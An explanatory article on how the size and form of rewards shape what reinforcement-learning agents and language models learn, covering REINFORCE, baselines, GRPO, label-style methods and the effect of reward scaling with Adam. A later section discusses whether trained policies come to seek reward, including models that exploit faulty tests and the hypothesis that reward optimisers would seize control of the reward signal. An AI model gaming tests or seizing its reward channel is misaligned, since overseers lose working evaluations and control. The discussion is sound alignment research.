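# How the scale and structure of rewards shape what reinforcement learning agents learn and how they generalise

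## How reward enters training

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions followed by high rewards more probable. Researchers developed these methods for games, robots and other control problems, and developers now also use them to train large language models. The language model writes an answer, and the reward comes either from a second model that predicts human ratings or from a checker that compares the answer with a known solution.

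Reward defines the goal of training and also helps set the size of each change to a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Introductions to the field usually present reward only as a goal: the designer rewards the outcome she wants, and training searches for the behaviour that receives the most reward. This description fits an idealised learner with unlimited experience, but a real learner makes a finite number of small changes, so their size matters. A reward of 10 and a reward of 1 for the same outcome can express the same goal and still train a network differently.

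### Two situations and two cues

In a simple example task, an agent (the program that acts) meets situation A half the time and situation B the other half. It can play "up" or "down", and a coin toss decides which is correct. The correct action gives a reward of 10 in situation A and 1 in situation B, and the wrong action gives no reward. An episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, ends after one action.

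The agent sees two arrows, cue 1 and cue 2. Cue 1 points to the correct action in A but the wrong one in B, while cue 2 points to the correct action in both. Each cue is a feature, a property of the input that behaviour can depend on. In a larger task, the features might be the colour and shape of an object, or the presence of a word in a prompt.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let the policy here have just two parameters, one weight per cue:

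$$p(\text{up}) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x_1$ is +1 if cue 1 points up and −1 if it points down, and likewise for $x_2$. With both weights at zero the agent tosses a coin. A large positive $w_2$ with a small $w_1$ makes it follow cue 2.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts as 7.29. The two-cue task has only one step, so the return equals the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that language-model training normally sets $\gamma$ to 1 because it optimises the whole answer rather than individual words. The value function gives the expected return from a situation under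 a given policy. For the coin-tossing agent, the value of A is 5 and the value of B is 0.5.

The best policy follows cue 2 and earns 5.5 per episode on average. A policy that follows cue 1 always fails in B but still earns 5 on average, about 9 per cent less. If the reward were 5.5 in both situations, following cue 1 would halve the average return.

### From reward to a change in the parameters

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. Write $\tau$ for one complete episode, $R(\tau)$ for its return and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current policy. Lambert's derivation takes a few lines:

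$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The second equality uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Its point is practical. The right-hand side is now an average over episodes, weighted by how often they occur, so running the agent a number of times gives an estimate of it. The logarithm also splits the probability of an episode into a sum of terms, some for the agent's actions and some for the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, which leaves

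$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The return multiplies it. Nothing in the formula involves the action that the agent ought to have taken.

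This is the REINFORCE rule, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for networks of randomly acting units. Williams proved that the average update never points downhill in expected reward. If all parameters share one learning rate, the average update is exactly proportional to the gradient. For a policy like the one above, his rule becomes

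$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\, r\,(y - p)\,x_j,$$

with $\alpha$ the learning rate, $y$ equal to 1 if the agent played up and 0 if it played down, and $p$ the probability of up.

An agent that starts with zero weights has $p = 0.5$. If it plays up correctly in situation A, where both cues point up, both weights rise by $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ (in units of $\alpha$). If it plays up correctly in situation B, where cue 1 points down, the weight on cue 2 rises by 0.5 and the weight on cue 1 falls by 0.5, so it takes ten successes in B to undo the weight that one success in A added to the misleading cue.

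### Baseline and advantage

Under the rule as it stands, an action that pays nothing changes nothing, and an action that pays anything at all becomes more probable, however poor the pay. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference level $b$, the baseline, and to multiply by $r - b$ instead of $r$. This leaves the average update as it was, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and

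$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The spread of individual updates around their average changes. The table gives the change in $(w_1, w_2)$, in units of $\alpha$, for each of the four equally likely kinds of episode the coin-tossing agent experiences.

| Episode | Reward | No baseline | Baseline 2.75 throughout | Baseline 5 in A, 0.5 in B |
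|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 10 | (5, 5) | (3.625, 3.625) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| A, wrong | 0 | (0, 0) | (1.375, 1.375) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| B, correct | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.875, −0.875) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| B, wrong | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1.375, 1.375) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| Average | 2.75 | (1.125, 1.375) | (1.125, 1.375) | (1.125, 1.375) |

Only the bottom row is the same under all three schemes. With a single baseline of 2.75 for both situations, a correct answer in B earns less than the baseline, so the update makes that answer less probable. The updates in B still favour correct answers on average, because they push harder against wrong ones. With a separate baseline for each situation, equal to its value, every episode in A produces the same update, and so does every episode in B. The difference between what an action earned and the value of the situation is the advantage, which here is plus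 or minus 5 in A and plus or minus 0.5 in B. Subtracting a baseline removes the general level of reward but keeps the tenfold difference in scale between the situations.

Williams's theorem holds for any admissible baseline, so, as he pointed out, it gives no reason to prefer one. He preferred a baseline that tracked recent rewards because in simulations it greatly sped up learning and sometimes changed the outcome. In his simple example, a single unit chooses between two outputs that both earn a positive reward, one larger than the other. Without a baseline, whichever output the unit chooses becomes more likely, so the weight follows a biased random walk and the unit may settle permanently on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely. The average update at any given weight is the same in both cases, but the unit can still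 end up choosing a different output.

### Group-relative advantages in language models

In language-model training, a good baseline used to require a second network. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard method, trains a value model of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

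$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and every token (word or word fragment) in the answer receives that same advantage. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question.

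The subtraction is a baseline, and the division changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. The rest of the GRPO objective limits how far the policy moves. It uses PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction since sampling. It also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, though many implementations omit this penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical paper on training with automatically checkable rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses GRPO's advantage formula as the standard definition, with a reward of 1 for an answer that the checker accepts and 0 for any other.

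### Changes of reward that keep the best policy

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the expected return of every policy by that number, so the ranking of policies does not change. A worked solution from Stanford's course CS234 uses this to simplify a problem in which rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Multiplying the rewards by $(1-\gamma)/R_{\max}$ puts all values between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy.

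Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is also harmless when all episodes have the same length. Over $T$ undiscounted steps every policy gains exactly $cT$. It is not harmless when the agent can end the episode. Suppose that at each of up to ten steps the agent may stay, which pays −1, or leave, which pays 0 and ends the episode. Then add 2 to every reward:

- Original rewards: leaving at once returns 0, leaving at the tenth step returns −9.
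- Every reward raised by 2: leaving at once returns 2, leaving at the tenth step returns 11.

Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step can change an agent's best policy from ending the episode immediately to prolonging it as long as possible. Language models also decide when to stop, but giving a single reward for the whole answer avoids this problem because the constant is added only once, whatever the answer's length. Adding the constant for every token would reward the model for writing more.

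In tasks that never end, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every discounted value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the agent does, so in principle the best actions stay the same. In practice, it can considerably harm methods that estimate values and act on the estimates. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between states matter for choosing actions, and these are at most about 2, but the network has to learn the shared offset of 100 first. Subtracting the average reward brings the values down to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In the paper's experiments, a constant shift in the rewards made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect methods that subtracted a running average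 of the reward.

Rescaling and shifting do not exhaust the possibilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised the full set for a fixed environment. A new reward $R_2$ keeps all the optimal policies of the old one exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

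for every state $s$ and action $a$, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\Psi$ serves as the new value function. Potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus for progress in a form that cancels out over an episode, is one member of this family. The condition is loose. It fixes which actions come out on top in each state and puts no limit on the margin by which they win.

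### Same best policy, different agent

The two-cue task gives an example of that looseness. If the rewards of 10 and 1 are replaced by 5.5 in both situations, the best policy is still to follow cue 2, and it still earns an average of 5.5 per episode. At zero weights, the average update for cue 2 also stays at 1.375. But the average update for cue 1 drops from 1.125 to zero, because the updates from situations A and B now cancel.

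After one average step with $\alpha = 1$, the agent trained on equal rewards acts correctly in situation B 80 per cent of the time, and the agent trained on rewards of 10 and 1 does so only 56 per cent of the time. On an input new to both agents, with cue 2 missing, the first chooses between the actions with equal probability, while the second follows cue 1 about 75 per cent of the time. The best policy for A and B does not specify what to do on this input, so it cannot determine which agent generalises correctly. These figures are calculated for a toy example after a single step. After long training, the weight on cue 1 depends on how the two cues compete.

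Skalse and colleagues' result for optimal policies does not carry over to policies that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage, a common model of imperfect choice. At temperature 1, such a policy chooses correctly more than 99.99 per cent of the time in situation A and 73 per cent of the time in situation B. Dividing all rewards by ten lowers these figures to 73 and 52.5 per cent, although the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues add that reinforcement learning algorithms used in practice often have no guarantee of reaching a global optimum, so it may be wiser to preserve the ranking of all policies than to preserve only which ones are optimal.

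A trained network's policy falls short of the best one, and the sizes of the rewards help determine which policy it learns. Two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore produce agents that learn and generalise differently. In the toy example, a table of updates fully explains the difference. In a network with millions of parameters, trained by algorithms that centre, divide or reshape the reward before using it, finding out which differences in reward still matter takes both theory and experiment.

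## Reward as a weight on the update and reward as a label

Supervised learning, the most common way to train a neural network, works from labels. Each training example comes with its correct output, and every update makes that output more probable. The REINFORCE rule has nearly the same form. Take an input $x$ with correct output $y^*$, and an output $a$ that the policy samples and that earns the advantage $\hat A$. The two updates are

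$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\ \ \text{(label)}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\,\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\ \ \text{(reward)}.$$

A label identifies the right output even if the network would almost never have produced it, whereas a reward only scores what the policy tried and doesn't identify what would have scored better. Unlike a label, a reward also has a size.

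### One update of each kind

The difference is hard to see when the only choices are up and down, because if "up" fails, "down" must have been right. Suppose instead that a policy chooses among four directions, with probabilities of 50 per cent for north, 30 for south, 15 for east and 5 for west. West is correct and earns a reward of 1; the others earn nothing.

The network computes a raw score for each direction, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A step that makes one direction more probable raises its logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other logit by that other direction's probability. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline equal to the expected reward, 0.05, the logits change like this:

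| Training signal | Frequency | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "west" | always | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.95 |
| Reward, policy tries north | 50% | −0.025 | +0.015 | +0.0075 | +0.0025 |
| Reward, policy tries south | 30% | +0.025 | −0.035 | +0.0075 | +0.0025 |
| Reward, policy tries east | 15% | +0.025 | +0.015 | −0.0425 | +0.0025 |
| Reward, policy tries west | 5% | −0.475 | −0.285 | −0.1425 | +0.9025 |
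| Reward, average | | −0.025 | −0.015 | −0.0075 | +0.0475 |

The average reward update is exactly one twentieth of the label update. When a single correct answer is worth 1, the expected reward is the probability $p$ of that answer. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the policy gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by the policy's current chance of success. At a success rate of one in a million, the average reward update is close to zero, while the label update has not shrunk. If several answers are correct, the average reward update favours the ones the policy already gives often, whereas the label update favours the one that somebody wrote down.

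### Reward as a learning-rate multiplier

The second-to-last line of the table is the label update times 0.95. Supervised training on the policy's own answer, with the learning rate multiplied by 0.95, would have changed the network in the same way. Turner (2024) generalises this in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describing reward as controlling the learning rate on each piece of experience. The description is exact for a single REINFORCE step on a given sample. Turner adds in footnotes that it is only roughly right for PPO with the Adam optimiser (a standard rule for turning gradients into steps), and that the multiplier in PPO is the advantage, not the reward.

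The description becomes misleading when the advantage is negative, as it is in 95 out of 100 tries here. A negative learning rate pushes the sampled answer down and shifts probability towards the answers that were already likely. After a failed try at north, the logit of south therefore rises six times as much as that of west. Pushing an answer down also has no natural stopping point. The gradient for a correct answer fades as its log-probability approaches the maximum of zero, but the log-probability of a wrong answer can fall without limit. The push on the wrong answer's logit even grows as the answer becomes less likely, from half the advantage at a probability of 50 per cent to nearly the whole advantage as the probability approaches zero. Fresh sampling limits the damage, since a policy rarely tries an answer that it has made very unlikely. Algorithms that reuse old samples for several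 updates lack this protection and rely on clipping.

In reinforcement learning the policy generates the data, so the size of a reward affects both how far the network moves now and what it learns from next. The multiplier reading leaves out the second effect because it suggests a fixed set of data that the network fits faster or slower. One lucky try at west raises its probability from 5 to about 16 per cent, so the next success takes about six tries on average, compared with twenty for the first. A supervised learner would have seen the label "west" every time. An early success with a merely adequate answer compounds in the same way as a success with the best one.

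### Classifying answers instead of weighting them

When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the step from weight to label is short. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewrites GRPO for this case as a contrastive loss, one that raises correct answers against wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of the old policy's answers to a prompt are correct, GRPO's advantage takes just two values:

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

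The reward now only sorts the answers into two classes. The success rate sets the weights, which determine each prompt's share of the total update.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, take the remaining step and train the policy as a classifier. Their method, REAL, starts from a complaint about GRPO. GRPO usually makes several updates on one batch of samples, so the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, drifts away from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the answers. To correct for this, the objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the two probabilities. Write $s_t = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$ for token $t$. The ratio is then $e^{s_t}$, its gradient is $e^{s_t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the token's weight in the update is

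$$|W_{\text{GRPO}}| = |\hat A|\,e^{s_t},$$

or zero where clipping applies. A token in a correct answer that has become half as probable since sampling gets half the push, although it needs more. A token in a wrong answer that has become twice as probable gets twice the push, and clipping does not act on that side, so a few such tokens could dominate the update.

The algebra is right, but the paper's measurements suggest that the problem is rare. In both correct and wrong answers, about 94 per cent of tokens had a ratio between 1 and 1.2, with an average weight of 1.00, and about 5 per cent more had an average weight of about 0.98. The under-weighted tokens made up 0.22 per cent of those in correct answers (average weight 0.69), and the over-weighted tokens made up 0.34 per cent of those in wrong answers (average weight 1.36). The ratio is also useful because it allows training on old samples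 in place of fresh ones without biasing the average update.

REAL gives each answer $k$ a score $\bar s^k$, the average of $s_t$ over its tokens. A positive score means that the answer has become more probable since sampling. The loss treats the score as a classifier's output and the reward as the class:

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{correct}} e^{-\bar s^i/\tau}\Big) + \log\Big(1+\sum_{\text{wrong}} e^{\bar s^j/\tau}\Big).$$

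The 1 in each logarithm is a fixed "anchor" at score zero. It makes correct answers rise above zero and wrong ones fall below, where otherwise only the gap between them would count. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. Differentiating gives the weight of a correct answer,

$$|W_{\text{REAL}}| = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{1+C_+e^{\bar s^k/\tau}}, \qquad C_+ = 1+\sum_{i\neq k}e^{-\bar s^i/\tau},$$

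where the sum runs over the other correct answers. Wrong answers get the same expression with the signs of the scores reversed. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so no weight can exceed $1/\tau$. Zhai and colleagues used $\tau = 0.5$, which makes the limit 2. In a group with four correct answers, each starts with a weight of 0.4. If the score of one of them drops to −0.5 while the others stay at zero, its weight rises to 0.81; at +0.5 it falls to 0.17. GRPO does the opposite.

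The team trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using eight answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, and GSPO computes the ratio and applies clipping for the whole answer instead of for each token.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
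|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.6 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 45.9 | 57.0 |
| GSPO | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| REAL | 52.6 | 63.2 |

REAL scores highest throughout, and in the smaller model its entropy (the randomness of the policy's choices) stayed steady, while GRPO's collapsed and DAPO's exploded. But GSPO, which still uses reward as a weight, scores 8.8 points above GRPO at 1.5B and only 0.7 below REAL. The paper elsewhere calls differences as large as 0.7 points insignificant, when it compares REAL with and without a penalty for drifting from another policy, and its tables give no spread across training runs. REAL's lead over GSPO is 1.7 points at 7B, and 1.2 on a second training set at 1.5B. An ordinary binary cross-entropy loss, the plainest form of reward as a label, reached 50.4 per cent at 1.5B, well above GRPO but below GSPO.

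It is also unclear what produces the gain. The log-ratio barely changes when averaged over a long answer, and the GSPO runs clipped the corresponding ratio once it had changed by 0.03 or 0.04 per cent. If REAL's scores stay in that range, its weights stay close to their starting values, and it behaves much like a policy gradient with a different set of fixed weights. One difference would still matter from the first step, because when all eight answers are correct, REAL gives each a weight of 0.22, while GRPO's advantages are all zero. Neither the comparison with GSPO nor the temperature test separates this effect from that of the bound. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises the bound to 10 and, according to the text, made training collapse early, but the results table lists 52.3 per cent for that setting.

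### Predicting the reward

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR*, turn the reward into something to predict. Their method, PACS, gives each of the $G$ answers to a question a score $\psi_i$ and reads $\sigma(\psi_i)$ as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. The score comes from the policy itself:

$$\hat r_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}, \qquad \psi_i = \hat r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j.$$

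Here $o_i$ is the answer, $q$ the question and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ an earlier copy of the policy that the training program replaces from time to time. An answer counts as "predicted correct" if the policy has raised its probability more than that of the other answers in the group. Training minimises the cross-entropy between prediction and reward, the standard loss for a yes-or-no label, and the update direction for one answer is

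$$\ell_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q) + \big(R_i-\sigma(\psi_i)\big)\nabla\psi_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and $\ell_i$ the log-likelihood that the prediction gave to it. Li and colleagues call the first term the actor, since it has the form of a policy gradient, and the second the critic, since it corrects the prediction. Williams's rule has the form $r(y-p)$, with the reward outside the bracket and the action taken inside. In the critic term the reward has moved inside the bracket, to the place of the label.

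At the start the two views coincide. While the policy still equals its earlier copy, all scores are zero and every prediction is 0.5. The scores in a group always sum to zero, so the constant drops out and the critic terms add up to

$$\sum_i\big(R_i-\tfrac12\big)\nabla\psi_i = \beta\sum_i\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q),$$

Leaving aside an optional reweighting of the two classes, this is an ordinary policy gradient in which each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the others. The methods diverge as the scores grow. Once a correct answer has a score of 2, its predicted probability is 0.88 and its residual is only 0.12, so it contributes less to the update. GRPO's advantage depends only on the rewards in the group, so it stays the same size as long as the mix of right and wrong answers does.

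Li and colleagues also cite as a benefit that PACS keeps learning when every answer in a group is wrong. In that case, the critic term can only even out the scores, because they sum to zero and so cannot all fall. Only the actor term can push the model away from the whole group. That term is negative for both right and wrong answers, and when it is equal for every answer in the group, its effect averages out over many samples, as a constant reward's would.

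After training on mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored one to three points higher with PACS than with GRPO on four contest benchmarks when it had one attempt per problem. With 64 attempts, it solved 64.0 per cent of the hardest set with PACS and 57.6 per cent with GRPO, but GRPO was ahead on the easiest set, 99.7 to 97.4. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the model scored 31.1 before training, 38.0 after GRPO and 46.0 after PACS. Two methods that use the same 0/1 rewards can therefore perform similarly on the kind of task they trained on and differ more on another kind. Li and colleagues credit the supervised formulation, and they also found that PACS kept more variety among its correct answers. The experiment does not isolate the effect of either, and it lacks a comparison with GSPO, whose results were close to REAL's.

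PACS also accepts graded rewards as soft labels, provided they lie between 0 and 1. For rewards from a learned model, Li and colleagues obtained that range by normalising within each group. The choice of scale still matters, because the rule that maps rewards into this range determines how much a difference in reward affects training.

### Does the trained policy pursue reward?

If reward is only a multiplier in a training program, the trained policy will not necessarily pursue it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally will not. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Many writers on AI risk had assumed that reinforcement learning produces such agents, and that they would seize control of the reward signal once they could.

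Turner's counterexample is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, and the update makes bin-filling actions more probable in similar situations. Nothing in the update makes the robot care about reward. If the training room has blue walls, success also correlates with blue walls, but nobody concludes that the robot will come to value them. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, then withdrew this wording in November 2022 as not true in general. The gradient formula supports the weaker claim that replaced it, that reward makes certain actions more probable in certain situations. The update changes every parameter that can make the rewarded action more probable, including parameters that had made it less probable.

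*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates the argument by contrasting a policy with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits. The dog eats the biscuit, but a policy only acts until the episode ends. A separate program then computes a reward and changes the policy's parameters. Ringer compares this to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that did, which eventually produces dogs that sit even though none was ever given a biscuit. The comparison is loose, because a policy gradient adjusts a single network by differentiating the probabilities of its actions instead of selecting among whole networks. It is still right about the point at issue, since the reward is not among the policy's inputs in the basic setup.

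Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first relies on convergence theorems, which guarantee a reward-maximising policy for some algorithms but assume that the learner tries everything. A robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward, to which Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things.

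### Policies that do track reward

Some systems are designed to predict reward. PPO trains a value model to do this but uses it only to compute updates, and the finished policy chooses actions without it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, uses its predictions to choose every move, searching through possible continuations and favouring moves with a high estimated chance of winning. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* concludes that such a program does optimise reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, which excludes AlphaZero.

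Another answer in the same discussion disputes the claim even within those limits. Its example has two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever, and if the rewards swap after training has stopped, it keeps pulling left. A second network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. It receives its past rewards as input, and the rewards swap during training. After training, with its parameters frozen, this network responds to a swap by pulling the losing lever a few times and then switching. REINFORCE contains no model of the levers and no plan, yet it has trained a policy that follows the reward when it moves. The training algorithm's lack of a goal therefore does not show that the trained policy lacks one.

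This refutes the general inference, though it does not produce a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. In the lever task, reward and task are the same, so the network never has to choose between them. The example also depends on feeding past rewards to the network. Ringer's statement that the model never sees the reward is true of a common training setup, but not of every setup. A language model that writes code and reads the test results before its next attempt already receives something close to its reward as input.

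In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that gradient descent should, over time, favour a policy that picks the actions it expects to be rewarded, because it will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. In Christiano's view, training yields "complete the task" instead of "get reward" only if the reward function matches the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, replied that training need not end at the policy with the highest reward. Regularisation can favour a policy that earns slightly less, and an agent that already wants to complete the task may avoid the experiences that would change that goal.

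The disagreement is about what happens when the reward doesn't match the intended task. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, a few of which are faulty. On every problem with sound tests, a model whose goal is working code and a model whose goal is reward write the same programs and get the same updates. Training can distinguish them only on problems with faulty tests, and only if the policy samples an answer that passes because of the fault, since only sampled answers are rewarded. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly observes that many current language models finish training without ever having tried certain ways of cheating that training would have reinforced.

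The same essay treats selection as one of two factors. In its simplified model of training, the maximum reward can come from seeking reward, from pursuing some other long-term goal for which reward is a useful means, or from a well-tuned patchwork of narrow habits. Rewards cannot separate motives that produce the same behaviour in training. The outcome then depends on the second factor, which is everything else that makes one motive easier to learn than another, such as simplicity or what the model already knew. Turner's robot is a poor guide to language models on this second factor because it starts with no idea of reward. A language model has been trained on text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before its first reward, so an update can strengthen an existing concern with the grader. Turner conceded in 2022 that his essay had not analysed this case.

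*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows Turner's thesis to the claim that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. The mathematics supports this claim, but not the prediction that capable policies will care only weakly about reward. Whether they do depends on what they knew beforehand and how often the grader was wrong. Experiments can test this prediction. OpenAI, for instance, trains two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences, and measures how far each copy's behaviour follows the preference its documents imply.

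## Multiplying every reward by the same number

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still change what a training system produces, because $c$ affects the system's components differently. In some components, adjusting the learning rate would exactly cancel the effect of $c$, so $c$ changes only the speed and stability of training. In others, $c$ changes the policy that training aims at, and no learning rate can undo that.

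In plain gradient ascent, multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate $\alpha$ by $c$, provided the baseline is scaled by $c$ too. In the two-cue task, rewards of 100 and 10 with $\alpha = 0.1$ give the same training run as rewards of 10 and 1 with $\alpha = 1$. If the rewards rise to 100 and 10 while $\alpha$ stays at 1, the first average step has the same direction but is ten times as long. After that step, the agent acts correctly in situation B 92 per cent of the time instead of 56, but on the new input without cue 2 it also follows the misleading cue 1 more than 99.99 per cent of the time instead of 75.

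Long steps can also make the effect of an unlucky first choice permanent. Suppose Williams's single unit chooses between outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.9, without a baseline and with $\alpha = 1$. If it happens to try the worse output first, the probability of the better one falls from 50 to 39 per cent. With all rewards ten times as large, it falls to 1 per cent, and the unit may never learn to prefer the better output. A smaller learning rate would prevent this, but whoever sets it has to know that the rewards are large enough to need one.

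### Adam and normalised advantages

Most large networks train with Adam rather than plain gradient ascent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and takes the step

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$, so it cancels, as Kingma and Ba noted in *Adam* (2014) for the case $\varepsilon = 0$. In practice $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant, and the factor no longer cancels when gradients are about the size of $\varepsilon$ or smaller. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces a step of $0.09\alpha$, and a gradient ten times as large produces a step of $0.5\alpha$.

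Adam cancels a constant factor only if it multiplies the whole loss. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this for forecasting models that learn from several data sources. When the loss gave more weight to sources with larger values, Adam made training faster and more stable than plain gradient descent, but those sources still dominated.

PPO implementations usually remove $c$ even earlier, by subtracting the mean advantage of a batch and dividing by the standard deviation, so the policy update is the same for every $c$. Group normalisation in language-model training has the same effect, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that it can also cancel the coefficient of an added reward. Without the division, a common factor again acts as a learning rate, because it multiplies all advantages equally and, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right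 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, leaves the relative influence of different prompts unchanged.

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) compared four ways of setting reward magnitudes for a language model that writes laboratory protocols, including constant scaling and a range symmetric around zero. The scores barely changed, as the algebra predicts for any method that normalises advantages. The result may not hold for methods without this normalisation.

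### The value network

A value network, or critic, is usually trained with a squared-error loss. When every reward is multiplied by $c$, this loss is $\tfrac12(v - cG)^2$, where $v$ is the prediction and $G$ is the original return. With larger rewards, the network has to output larger numbers, and its errors grow in proportion.

If a critic is linear in its weights and starts at zero, multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies its whole learning curve by $c$ under plain gradient descent, so the error as a percentage of the return falls at the same pace. In networks with several layers, larger rewards can require a smaller learning rate. Consider a network with two weights, output $v = uw$ and target $y$. At the solution, the curvature of the loss is $u^2 + w^2$, which is at least $2y$ because $uw = y$. Gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature,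 so below $1/y$ at best. A learning rate of 0.05 can therefore work for a return of 10 but is five times too large for a return of 100.

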